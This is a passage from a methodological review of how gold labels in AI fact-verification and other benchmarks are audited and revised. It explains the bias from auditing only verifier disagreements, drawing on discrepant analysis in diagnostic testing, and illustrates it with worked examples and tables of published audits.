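Agents have audited benchmarks on a much larger scale outside fact verification. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for faults in each task's instructions, software environment and grading, with no challenger to respond to. It reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks.

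To check such reports, the researchers compared an earlier run on Opus 4.6 with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. The agent fully identified 14 of the 21 known problems and partly identified another three. Of its own findings, 58% fully matched a known problem, and 71% matched at least partly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out about a similar tool that a finding without a match can still be correct, because the list of known problems may be incomplete. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on tasks that the maintainers had left alone, they fully confirmed eight. This record makes the agent very useful for finding suspicious items, but the 25.7% is a count of its objections, some of which are wrong.

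### How much auditing is enough

Experts' time is the main resource Audit-then-Score uses, so Huang and colleagues tested whether every dispute needs an audit. They replayed the experts' recorded decisions but applied only a random share of them in each round. The figures are accuracies on the micro-golds.

| Share of disputes audited | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
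| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three quarters of the disputes finished only two micro-golds behind auditing all of them. The replay probably makes partial auditing look better than it would be in practice, because the experts made their later decisions after working through every earlier dispute. With fewer audits, they would have known the reports less well.

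The researchers also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if a human auditor and an agent auditor both accepted the proposal. This rule raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round and lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The third-round difference is a single micro-gold item, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stricter rule is better.

Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. DeepFact-Bench, as the researchers call it, has 944 claims, including 323 from computer science that they labelled in-house. On the 621 test claims, the effort was divided as follows:

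| Stage | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First labelling | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first labelling. In the last two, the experts spent roughly 30% as much time per claim as they had at the start. Auditing takes less expert time than having a second expert label everything, but someone still has to produce the initial labels. Even in the third audit, 29% of the claims needed an expert's attention.

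### A challenger that helps write the answer key

Under the update rule, each accepted proposal replaces a label the challenger contradicted with one it matches, and no other label changes. The challenger's score therefore rises by the number of accepted proposals divided by N, and it can never fall. A challenger that disputes 40 of 200 labels starts at 80% and finishes at 85% if the auditor accepts ten of its proposals.

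The challenger gains these points even when the auditor was wrong to accept the challenge. The agent would gain points for all 36 micro-golds on which the experts switched to its side in the first audit, including four where they replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

It is unclear how much this affected the published scores, but it probably doesn't explain the largest gaps. On the final labels, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 is 83.4% accurate, while GPT-Researcher, which never challenged labels, is 69.1% accurate. SmolAgents did challenge labels and still scored only 68.8%. The Gemini 2.5 Pro version of DeepFact-Eval took no part in the audits and scored 81.5%, close to the GPT-4.1 version, which did. The GPT-5 version's score of 87.2% is harder to interpret. It was the last challenger, and its lead of about four points over the GPT-4.1 version is small enough that labels favouring it could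 explain much of the difference.

The other verifiers also could not be used to challenge the labels. Since none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the micro-golds, Huang and colleagues ran no further audits and scored them on the existing labels. This saved expert time, but it meant that these verifiers were scored against fixed labels, which Audit-then-Score is supposed to prevent.

Labels could also drift gradually towards the challengers' habits of searching and reasoning. The risk is greater when agents do the auditing, because all three agents in the study ran on OpenAI models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every automated judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This bias was slightly stronger when the judges didn't know which model had written each answer. The judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they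 favoured their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a judge's preference for its own family can also arise because those answers are better, so researchers have to control for quality before they call it bias.

Huang and colleagues foresaw this drift and proposed two safeguards. They will keep checking accuracy on hidden micro-golds, and experts will re-audit the benchmark once accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts. Both are sensible but fairly loose. On 944 claims, agents could change 47 labels before the experts had to re-audit the benchmark, enough to move a score by five points. The GPT-4.1 and Gemini versions of DeepFact-Eval are less than two points apart. The micro-golds would show whether an auditor had started to miss planted errors, but not whether it had become lenient about broad claims such as the one on reinforcement learning. The researchers have also shown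 the current micro-golds to their experts, so they would need new micro-golds to test the same people again.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a process that gave models less influence over the result. It was used for lexEN, a benchmark for identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Models flagged 363 suspicious labels, and three lexicographers then independently chose the right sense for each. The screen highlighted the senses that either the old labels or the models had marked as plausible, but the lexicographers did not know which sense was the old label or which one a model preferred. A sense became the label if two of the three chose it, and 211 labels changed.

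The lexicographers did not have to weigh any model's argument, but the researchers acknowledge that the corrections still favour language models, because only labels that models had disputed could change. They therefore checked whether the corrections also benefited models from families that had not helped flag labels, including one model released afterwards. Huang and colleagues could run a similar test by scoring an uninvolved verifier on the first and last versions of DeepFact-Bench.

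### Keeping scores comparable

If the labels keep changing, a score of 80% from one year and 83% from the next may not be comparable. Huang and colleagues keep a copy of every version and a log of accepted changes, and they require each result to be reported with its version. To compare verifiers over time, researchers can test them all on one frozen version or rescore saved verdicts against a newer one. Huang and colleagues' July 2026 paper reports its main scores on a frozen release. Using a frozen release makes comparisons consistent, but it also preserves any bias in the labels.

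Security researchers have adopted similar rules. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that find vulnerabilities in code, gives each version an identifier calculated from its labels and source material, so any correction changes the identifier. Its maintainers also publish instructions for challenging a label. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) requires a new release when a label is revised, and old results stay tied to the old release.

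Versions are also useful when the guidelines are the problem. In Audit-then-Score, the auditor accepts or rejects a verdict. This works well if one side has better evidence, but badly for a claim like the one about Lawson, where one rationale fits the Japanese company and the other fits the American dairy business. An auditor could change the label to "false", and the next could reasonably change it back. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by supplying the whole report as context, but some reports will be unclear too.

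*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which reviewers, after settling a dispute, may correct the human rater, improve the automated judge or revise the guidelines. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) recommends publishing revised definitions as a new version and reporting results on the old and new versions together. With such a procedure, the Lawson dispute could lead to a rule for reading a company name that fits two firms, and annotators could apply it to every similar claim.

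## The view that the original labels should stand, and the bias in auditing only disagreements

Keeping the original labels is the surest way to stop a verifier from influencing the labels it is scored against. Researchers who take this position accept that some gold labels are wrong, but they object to changing them in response to the system under test. They use audits to understand a verifier's mistakes, not to raise its score.

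Fixed labels make it possible to compare a new verifier with results from years earlier without rerunning the old systems or tracking versions. With fixed labels, a developer also can't gain from a persuasive but mistaken argument against a label. In Audit-then-Score, by contrast, the challenger's score can rise during the audit but can't fall.

### An audit that left the scores alone

*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) followed this policy. The system checks whether a model's answer matches a reference answer, for example whether "6.79" matches "6.79 Nm" when the question asks for newton metres. A library of small programs handles the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest. On four benchmarks with 8,295 items in total, the system agreed with the gold label about 93% of the time, which left roughly 585 disagreements.

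Zhao and colleagues took 20 disagreements from each of four benchmarks and sorted the 80 cases into four categories: a true verifier error, an ambiguous or underspecified reference answer, a question with several valid answers, and a likely mistake in the label or the reference. They judged 27 cases to be verifier errors. The other 53, about two thirds, did not clearly count against the verifier, but the researchers kept the original labels for scoring.

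Changing the labels would have had a large effect. The system led the best competitor on each benchmark by 0.1 to 0.5 points, or three to six items. If the researchers had credited it with two thirds of its disagreements, its overall accuracy would have risen from 93% to almost 98%, while the competitors' disagreements would not have been audited. Much of that credit would have been undeserved, since an ambiguous reference answer doesn't make the system's verdict correct. The people sorting the cases had built the system, and they could see both its verdict and the benchmark's label.

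The same audit also shows the weakness of keeping the original labels. When so many disagreements are doubtful, a three-item lead is poor evidence that one system is better than another.

The small programs made 2,665 of the decisions, and none of these contradicted a gold label, so the audit did not cover them. But Zhao and colleagues designed the programs to pick up annotators' unstated conventions, so some of the verdicts that match the gold labels may repeat an annotator's mistake, which an audit limited to disagreements can't find.

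### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have debated this problem since the 1990s. To evaluate a new test for an infection, they compare it with an older test, which often misses cases. For chlamydia, the older test was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a sample. Culture very rarely gives a positive result for someone who isn't infected, but it misses some real infections. If a new test detects those infections, a simple comparison counts its correct results as errors.

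Laboratories dealt with this by applying a third test, called the resolver, to the samples on which the first two disagreed. Where the resolver contradicted the older test, they replaced the older test's result with the resolver's and recalculated the new test's performance. This procedure is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Alonzo and Pepe (1998) report in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* that laboratories had used it since at least 1984, but that the first published criticism appeared only in 1996.

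An audit of a verifier's disagreements has the same structure. The verifier corresponds to the new test, the gold label to culture, and the auditor to the resolver.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new diagnostic tests before companies can sell them. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates the problem with an invented study of 220 people whose true condition is known:

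| New test | Older test | People | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver applied only to the nine disagreements shows that the new test is right in eight of them, which raises the apparent agreement to 219 people, or 99.5%. But the new test is right about only 212 people, or 96.4%, because both tests are wrong about seven of the people on whom they agree, and the resolver was not applied to those cases.

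The FDA therefore recommends against revising results in this way. Its guidance isn't binding, but it points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. In the example, coin tosses would typically resolve four or five of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor, giving it an average score of about 98%.

Discrepant analysis has remained in use all the same. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* (2009) evaluated a test for one of the bacteria that cause pneumonia. After a second look at the disputed samples, the test's sensitivity (the share of infected samples it detects) rose from 91% to 100%, and its specificity (the share of uninfected samples it correctly clears) rose from 96% to 100%. A later review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), concluded that researchers should generally avoid the method because its estimates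 are biased.

### The size of the bias

For a benchmark with two labels, the bias is easy to derive. Suppose a verifier matches the gold label on A of N claims and differs from it on the other D. Where they differ, exactly one of them is right, and r is the share of these disagreements on which it is the verifier. Where they match, they are either both right or both wrong, and e is the share of these agreements on which both are wrong. If the auditor makes no mistakes, the three scores are:

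Published score = A / N

Audited score = (A + rD) / N

True score = (A(1 − e) + rD) / N

If a verifier matches the labels on 850 of a benchmark's 1,000 claims, its published score is 85.0%. If an auditor then examines only the 150 disagreements and finds the verifier right on 60% of them, or 90 claims, the audited score is (850 + 90) / 1,000, or 94.0%. But if the verifier and the label are both wrong on 5% of the agreements, which nobody examined, the true score is (850 × 0.95 + 90) / 1,000, or 89.75%.

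The audited score is too high by eA/N, which is 4.25 points here. Since r doesn't appear in this expression, a more careful audit of the disagreements can't reduce the bias. The only way to measure it is to find out how many agreements are wrong, as these variations on the example show:

| Agreements on which both are wrong | Published score | Audited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
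| 2% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 89.75% |
| 10% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 85.5% |

The auditor's records would be identical in all four cases.

The published score is usually wrong too. It differs from the true score by (rD − eA)/N, so the audited score is closer to the truth only if rD is more than twice eA, meaning that the audit finds more than twice as many wrong labels as remain hidden among the agreements. In the example, it finds 90 and leaves about 42 hidden, so the audited score is closer, but only by half a point. If e were 6% instead of 5%, the published score would be closer. In the FDA's example, the resolver corrects eight results and seven errors stay hidden, so the original figure of 95.9% is much closer to the truth than the revised 99.5%.

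Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, also concluded that neither the original nor the revised estimate of sensitivity and specificity is certain to be less biased. Which one is less biased depends on how the older test's errors are distributed. They cite a hypothetical case in which a test that detects 98% of infections appears to detect only 67%, because the older test is so often wrong. Leaving the original labels unchanged can therefore do more harm than discrepant analysis would.

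An audit of disagreements can still measure, without this bias, how much more accurate the verifier is than the labels. The labels are right on A(1 − e) + (1 − r)D claims. Subtracting this from the verifier's total cancels the agreements, and dividing by N gives a difference in accuracy of (2r − 1)D/N. In the example, the verifier is right on 89.75% of the claims and the labels on 86.75%, a difference of 3 points. An auditor who has seen only the 150 disagreements can report this difference but neither percentage.

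The FDA is more cautious, and accepts only that a perfect resolver can show which of two tests is right more often. It is concerned with sensitivity and specificity, and the difference between two tests' sensitivities can't be calculated without knowing how many people are infected.

### When the bias is small

Discrepant analysis has had defenders. A 1998 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Microbiology*, *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates Computed by Discrepant Analysis*, examined the conditions under which laboratories would compare a DNA-based chlamydia test with culture. It found little bias in the specificity estimate, and generally less than from relying on culture alone. The sensitivity result was less reassuring, because the estimate's accuracy depended heavily on whether culture ever produced false positives.

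The FDA's example fits this pattern:

| | Older test as the key | After revision | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Revision improves the estimate of specificity but makes the estimate of sensitivity much worse, because uninfected people are far more common. Six infected people whom both tests missed make almost no difference among the 174 people counted as uninfected after the revision, but they are a large share of the 51 who are actually infected.

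In *Discrepant analysis* (2001), Hadgu rejected the defence, arguing that the overestimate can be large and that a new test should have no part in deciding who is infected. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) was more neutral. It calculated the bias under various conditions and found that it usually favoured the new test, and that its size depended on the accuracy of all three tests and on the proportion of abnormal samples.

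Alonzo and Pepe give an example from an earlier study, which tested 324 people for chlamydia with culture, PCR (which detects the bacterium's DNA) and EIA, the antibody-based test under evaluation. EIA's sensitivity was 87.0% when judged against culture, and 92.3% after PCR was used to resolve the ten disagreements between the two. Alonzo and Pepe also used the PCR results for the 294 samples that were negative on both culture and EIA, and counted a sample as infected if either culture or PCR was positive. EIA's sensitivity then fell to 82.8%, below the original estimate.

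PCR had found only two infections among those 294 samples. The rest of the fall comes from one sample that was positive in culture but negative in PCR, which the new rule counted as infected. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294, or about 3%, EIA's sensitivity would have been 66.7%. The share of all samples that EIA classified correctly hardly changed, at 96.9% against culture, 98.5% after resolution and 97.5% under the new rule.

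This matters for benchmarks where one label is rare. Suppose most claims are true and a verifier's main job is to catch the false ones. A few false claims that both the annotators and the verifier marked "supported" would barely affect accuracy, but they could make the verifier look much better at catching false claims than it is. Macro F1 gives the rare label as much weight as the common one, so it would be affected more than accuracy.

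The defence of discrepant analysis therefore works best for overall accuracy on a benchmark whose agreements are almost always right. This has to be measured for each benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found problems in 3% of unflagged items. If the 850 agreements in the example had wrong labels at the same rate, the audited score would be about 2.5 points too high.

### Verifiers that had no audit

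Auditing one verifier's disagreements also distorts its comparison with others. Suppose a second verifier, B, is exactly as good as the first, A. B matches 850 of the original labels and is right on 90 of its 150 disagreements. A also contradicted the wrong label on 50 of these 90 claims, but agreed with the wrong label on the other 40.

The auditor examines only A's disagreements and corrects 90 labels. B gains 50 points, one for each corrected label it had also disputed. It loses 40 points on the other corrected claims, where it had matched the old label. Those losses are fair, since B was wrong. But B was also right on 40 claims where A had accepted a wrong label. The auditor never examined those, so B is still marked wrong on them.

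| | Original labels | After auditing A only | After auditing both | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 85.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 89.75% |
| Verifier B | 85.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 89.75% |

The audit created an 8-point gap between two equally accurate verifiers. If the researchers had copied B's score from an earlier paper instead of rescoring B, the gap would have been 9 points.

Auditing the disagreements of both verifiers closes the gap and removes most of the bias. Each verifier disagrees with some wrong labels that the other accepted, so only two or three errors go undetected. Real verifiers would rarely do this well, because the same claims tend to be difficult for all of them and models with similar training often make the same mistakes. More errors would therefore remain among the claims on which every verifier agrees with the label.

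A fairer rule would choose which labels to check without using the verifier under test. Alonzo and Pepe propose this for medicine and call it a "composite reference standard". Researchers combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, and the new test can't be one of them. The nearest equivalent in claim verification is to use one group of verifiers to select labels for review and to score a different group. Seo and colleagues did this when they left the four verifiers they used for selection out of their results. This helps less if the two groups are similar. Alonzo and Pepe raise the same worry about a resolver, the test used to settle disagreements, when it makes the same kinds of errors as the new test. The worry applies equally to a language model that audits another language model.

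### Checking a sample of the agreements

The most direct remedy is to audit some of the agreements too. When it is impractical to apply the best available test to everyone, the FDA suggests applying it to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

In the example, an auditor might check all 150 disagreements and 200 of the 850 agreements, chosen at random. Suppose 10 of the 200 turn out to be wrong. That gives an estimate of 5% for e, and the true-score formula then gives 89.75%. Since only part of the agreements were checked, the estimate has a standard error of:

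(A / N) × √(e(1 − e) / m) = 0.85 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.013

Here m is the number of agreements checked. The 95% interval runs from 87.2% to 92.3%, about 2.6 points either way. A standard correction for having checked nearly a quarter of all the agreements would narrow it slightly. This interval is for accuracy on these 1,000 claims. An interval for accuracy on new claims would be wider, because it would also have to allow for the choice of claims.

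The auditor has to weight the two groups differently, because the audit covered every disagreement but fewer than a quarter of the agreements. The verifier was right on 90 of the disagreements and 190 of the sampled agreements, or 280 of the 350 claims checked. Reporting this as 80% accuracy would be a mistake, because each sampled agreement has to count as 850/200, or 4.25, claims. Alonzo and Pepe likewise multiply the counts in a sampled group by the inverse of the fraction sampled.

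The extra work is modest. If two people checked each item at the pace of Seo and colleagues' annotators, 200 agreements would take about 27 hours. Checking 100 would take half as long, but if the error rate were again 5%, the margin of error would widen to about 3.6 points. If a random sample of 200 agreements contains no errors, e is probably below 1.5%, and the audited score is unlikely to be more than about 1.3 points too high.

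Hawkins and colleagues worked out the standard errors for the more complicated case of sensitivity. In their invented example, 3,000 samples are divided into four groups by their results on the new test and the older one, and a perfect resolver examines 200 samples from each group. The new test appears to have a sensitivity of 90% when compared with the older test, but the audit of these 800 samples gives an estimate of 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Comparing the new test directly with the resolver would have required the resolver to examine about 1,450 samples for the same precision.

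Dividing the sample by label also makes sense when one label is rare. In the chlamydia study, the two hidden infections were among 294 agreed negatives, and a random sample of 50 would probably have contained neither. A benchmark maker who cares about missed false claims should therefore sample heavily from the claims that the verifier and the annotators both marked "supported".

A simpler design is to check a random sample of the whole benchmark, regardless of any verifier's verdict. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, did this for the language-model labels they used to compare methods for grading answers. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations of randomly chosen items and agreed with the model's labels 97.5% of the time. An error that a grading method shared with the labels was as likely to enter the sample as any other. On several of the multiple-choice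 tasks, the best methods are within half a point of each other, a difference that means little when people disagreed with 2.5% of the labels on average across all tasks.

A random sample of this kind contains few disagreements, so auditors learn less from it about why a particular verifier and the labels differ. In the example, 350 claims chosen at random would include about 52 of the 150 disagreements. But auditors can reuse the result for every verifier tested on the benchmark, while the estimate of e applies only to the verifier whose agreements were sampled.

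### Publishing both scores

Researchers who can't check any agreements can still report their audit without misleading anyone. The FDA recommends publishing the original comparison and, if the laboratory has retested the disagreements, listing those results separately. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), a study of a test for joint infections, reports what the researchers found when they investigated the disputed samples, but bases the test's performance figures on the original results.

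*Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) shows how a study can still end up reporting the revised figure. The researchers followed up 62 disputed results and could not resolve 34 of them, yet they report that agreement on positive samples "improved" to 95.3%. The figure rose because they changed the results they compared the test with, while the test stayed the same.

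For a verifier, the equivalent report would give the score on the original labels, then the number of disagreements audited, the outcome of each and the revised score. Readers could then compare the verifier with others on the original labels and still learn that many of its apparent errors are doubtful. The revised score should come with a statement that nobody checked the agreements, because readers could otherwise easily mistake that score for an estimate of accuracy.

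Papers on verifiers usually call the share of matching labels "accuracy". "Agreement with the gold labels" would be more exact, and would make it clear that a better verifier can have a lower score. The FDA makes a similar distinction when a new test is compared with an older one known to be fallible, asking laboratories to report "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

Ambiguous claims need separate treatment, because neither the verifier nor the label is plainly right. The FDA warns that discarding unclear results from diagnostic tests is likely to bias estimates of performance. It suggests calculating performance twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. An audit can treat ambiguous claims in a similar way. If the verifier was right on 60 of the 150 disagreements and wrong on 60, and the other 30 are ambiguous, its revised score is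 91.0% when the ambiguous claims count against it and 94.0% when they count in its favour. Both figures are still biased because the agreements were not checked, and some of those will be ambiguous too.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Researchers sometimes already know roughly how many of a benchmark's labels are wrong, for example from an earlier audit of a random sample. They may then be tempted to correct a verifier's score with a formula instead of annotating further.

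Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use such a formula for a related problem. They want to know what share of a model's answers are correct when the judge marking them is another model that makes mistakes. Their method goes back to a 1978 correction for medical screening. If p is the share of answers the judge marks correct, q₁ the chance that it accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one, the true share of correct answers is:

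θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The formula also works for a verifier scored against imperfect labels. The gold label now plays the part of the judge, "accepting" a verdict by matching it. Suppose a share ℓ of the labels is wrong, and the labels are no more likely to be wrong where the verifier is wrong than where it is right. With two labels, both q₀ and q₁ are then 1 − ℓ, and the formula becomes:

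True score = (p − ℓ) / (1 − 2ℓ)

For a published score of 85% and a label error rate of 5%, this gives 0.80 / 0.90, or 88.9%.

The formula's result depends mostly on the assumption that model errors and label errors are independent. In the example with 1,000 claims, the labels are wrong on 90 of the disagreements and about 42 of the agreements, or 13.25% of all claims. The formula adjusts the published score from 85.0% to 97.6%, which is further from the true score of 89.75% than either the published score or the audited one.

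It fails because the errors in the example aren't independent. The label is wrong on 10% of the claims the verifier gets right, but on 41% of those it gets wrong. Errors are probably correlated in practice too, since a claim that confuses annotators will often confuse a verifier, and one trained on the annotators' labels may learn their mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues call the independence assumption "highly questionable" for most medical tests.

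Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. For a verifier, this means checking a sample of its verdicts and measuring how often the gold label agrees with the right ones and how often it disagrees with the wrong ones. In the example, those rates are 90.0% and 58.5%, and the formula gives the correct 89.75%. The method works even if the calibration set and the benchmark have different proportions of right and wrong verdicts, as long as the two rates are the same in both.

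This method takes about as much annotation as sampling the agreements directly. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones, and marks 30% of the answers correct. They calculate that an interval narrower than 10 points then needs about 200 calibration items. They also show that the best split of those items between right and wrong answers is often uneven, and they use a small pilot sample to choose it. The method treats the human verdict as the truth, so it can't correct for claims on which careful people disagree.

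A researcher who knows only the label error rate, ℓ, can still set limits on the true score without assuming independence. When there are only two possible labels, each wrong label means that either a correct answer was marked wrong or an incorrect one was marked right, so the true score can't differ from the published score by more than ℓ. If the published score is 85% and the error rate is 5%, the true score is between 80% and 90%. In the 1,000-claim example, where 13.25% of the labels are wrong, the limits are about 72% and 98%.

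## How often the verifier is really wrong

An audit's effect on a verifier's score depends on what share of the disagreements are verifier errors. Published estimates of that share range from about 20% to almost 90%. Much of this range comes from how researchers chose the cases and which answers they let the judges give, though labels and verifiers also vary in quality.

### Audits with opposite results

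Cao, He and colleagues (2026) found in *MERMAID* that the label was right in only a third of the cases where their verifier disagreed with it. The verifier is an agent that breaks a claim into subject, relation and object, searches the web and research databases, and keeps the evidence to reuse on later claims. They tested it on three collections of claims from language models' answers, including Factcheck-Bench, and reduced all the labels to true or false. They then reviewed every disagreement by hand and judged each claim true, false or uncertain. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

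| Gold label | Agent's verdict | Disagreements | Agent right | Label right | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | 122 | 67 | 40 | 15 |
| True | False | 44 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | | 166 | 89 (54%) | 55 (33%) | 22 (13%) |

The reviewers worked from the evidence the agent had retrieved, so they could easily miss whatever it had missed. Some of their decisions are also debatable. Their example of a wrong label is "false" for the claim that Justice William O. Douglas was still alive in 1980. They counted the claim as true because Douglas was alive for part of that year, until his death in January. Someone who takes the claim to mean the whole year would keep the label.

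An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks came out almost the other way. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on the same answer and the gold label was different. This produced 1,140 flags, nearly nine tenths of them from just two of the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions, using searches limited to authoritative sources such as vulnerability databases and internet standards. It could choose among four outcomes:

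| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Label wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Some of the labels are clearly wrong. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the answer key has 60 bytes instead of 52. Other cases are less clear. For one software flaw, the official US database lists two severity assessments. The gold label matches one of them, but GPT-5.4 called it wrong because the other fits the description of the flaw better.

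Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested, so any bias would probably have favoured the models, which makes the 65.4% more convincing. The 23.8% is only the share of flagged questions with a wrong label, and Berriche and colleagues warn against reading it as an error rate for the benchmarks.

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) examined a task closer to opinion than to fact. GPT-5.2 classified sentences about abortion as arguments for it, arguments against it or neither. Its answer differed from the gold label on 442 sentences. One annotator relabelled them all and marked those that could plausibly have more than one label as borderline.

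| | Cases | Annotator kept the label | Annotator agreed with GPT-5.2 | Annotator agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 205 | 115 | 83 | 7 |
| Not borderline | 237 | 231 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 442 | 346 | 87 | 9 |

Pietroń and colleagues counted 355 cases (80.3%) as model errors, including the nine in which the annotator agreed with neither side. They describe the exercise as a limited pilot, which is fair because each original label came from seven crowd workers and each new one from a single person. They also note that someone would need to check the sentences on which GPT-5.2 and the label agreed.

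The highest share among the four comes from a study of models that answer questions about images. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, collected questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one from the same family got wrong. Three of the researchers sorted 127 of these questions into genuine errors by the larger model, format mismatches, and bad or ambiguous annotations. By majority vote, 84.3% were genuine errors and the other 15.7% had a bad or ambiguous annotation.

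### The shares side by side

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines 521 database queries that models had written in response to ordinary questions. The queries gave the right result on the benchmark's own database but failed on a suite of extra test databases. The audit, which relied mainly on AI labelling, attributed 26.1% of these conflicts to mistakes by the models, 37.4% to underspecified questions, 20.5% to suspected faults in the reference queries, and 15.9% to suspected faults in the test data.

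At the other extreme, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a small model that chooses among options in reply to a message. A language model from a different family relabelled all 1,065 test items and disagreed with the gold label on 37. Only 11% of the small model's mistakes were on those 37 items. On the other 89%, the relabelling model and the gold label agreed on an answer that the small model had not given.

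The table sets these results beside the audits from earlier sections, in order of the share that counted against the verifier.

| Audit | Cases examined | Judges | Possible findings | Verifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues (CLEARFACTS) | 344 disputes with a persuasive argument against the label | Two researchers per item | Verifier wrong, label wrong, ambiguous | 20% |
| Wei and colleagues (SAFE) | 100 random disagreements | Researchers searching the open web | Verifier right or not | At most 24% |
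| *Certified Against Which Oracle?* | 521 queries that passed one test and failed another | Mainly AI labelling | Model error or one of several faults in the test | 26% |
| Cao and colleagues | All 166 disagreements | Researchers with the agent's evidence | True, false, uncertain | 33% |
| Zhao and colleagues (AutoVerifier) | 80 disagreements, 20 per benchmark | Researchers who saw both verdicts | Verifier error, ambiguous reference, several valid answers, faulty label | 34% |
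| Nahum and colleagues | All 182 disputed labels among 640 items | Two researchers who saw neither verdict | Consistent, inconsistent | 54% |
| Berriche and colleagues | 998 questions on which many models agreed against the label | GPT-5.4 with searches | Label right, label wrong, both wrong, uncertain | 65% |
| Pietroń and colleagues | All 442 disagreements on one topic | One annotator | For, against, no argument, with a mark for borderline cases | 80% |
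| Saxena and colleagues | 127 questions that a smaller model got right | Three researchers | Genuine error, bad or ambiguous annotation, format mismatch | 84% |
| *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* | All of one model's mistakes on 1,065 items | A second language model | Same answer as the label or a different one | 89% |

Some published percentages don't fit into such a table. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that adjudicators chose "hallucination" in 82.93% of the conflicts on one benchmark and 73.00% on another. These figures don't show how often the verifier was wrong, because either side could have given that verdict in any particular conflict.

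### Choices that move the share

Several of these audits selected cases in a way that favoured one side. Seo and colleagues favoured the verifiers by screening out many of their weaker objections. Saxena and colleagues favoured the labels, because their research question required cases where a smaller model had matched the label. A model seldom matches a wrong label unless it makes the same mistake, so their sample probably contained few wrong labels.

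The estimated error rate also depends on who judges the disagreements. Saxena and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sort a larger sample of 1,300 questions using the same prompt. GPT-5.4 found annotation problems in 2.6% of them, which would put the larger models at fault in the other 97.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 found problems in 10.5%, compared with 15.7% for the human majority on the smaller sample. The two models gave the same answer on 90.8% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.30 because both nearly always answered "genuine error".

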